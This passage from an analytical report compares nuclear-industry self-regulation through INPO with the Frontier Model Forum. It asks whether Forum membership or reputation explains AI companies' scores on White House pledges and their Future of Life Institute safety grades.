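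Most experts consider INPO a success. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did in the chemical industry. The NRC's own rules and the operators' growing experience could explain some of the improvement. INPO itself also wrote the account of its work in the NRC report. It is fairly certain that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution in its first decade, but less certain how much of the nuclear industry's record is due to INPO.

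INPO is also having trouble getting new companies to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, thought it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Even a respected industry body may depend on the regulator to get companies to join.

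### Does membership or reputation predict conduct?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House pledges, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself accounts for some of this gap, because two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, which the Forum exists to do. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

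That still doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour. It admits only companies with a record of safety work, so its members should score well even if it does nothing. Amazon and Meta had belonged for just seven months when the scoring period ended. Six of the first seven companies to sign the pledges are also in the Forum, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of early commitment from that of membership. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

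The Future of Life Institute's grades give a little more reason to look at individual companies. Anthropic and Meta both belong to the Forum, yet the gap between their grades is about three times the gap between Meta's and those of Zhipu, the highest-graded company outside it. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Neither joined or left the Forum in that time, so membership can't explain the changes.

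Being well known doesn't seem to guarantee good conduct either, since Apple scored 13%. A reputation for safety may matter more, since Anthropic uses its own to win customers and recruits. But people judge that reputation partly from the same documents that the graders read, so it can't independently predict the grades.

There are too few companies to settle this by comparing averages. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a programme's effect is hard to measure in a concentrated industry, because nearly all the companies tend to join at once. Researchers could learn more by comparing individual model releases. If xAI joined the Forum, for example, they could check whether xAI began publishing its safety reports sooner after each release, and whether companies outside the Forum sped up as much over the same period.
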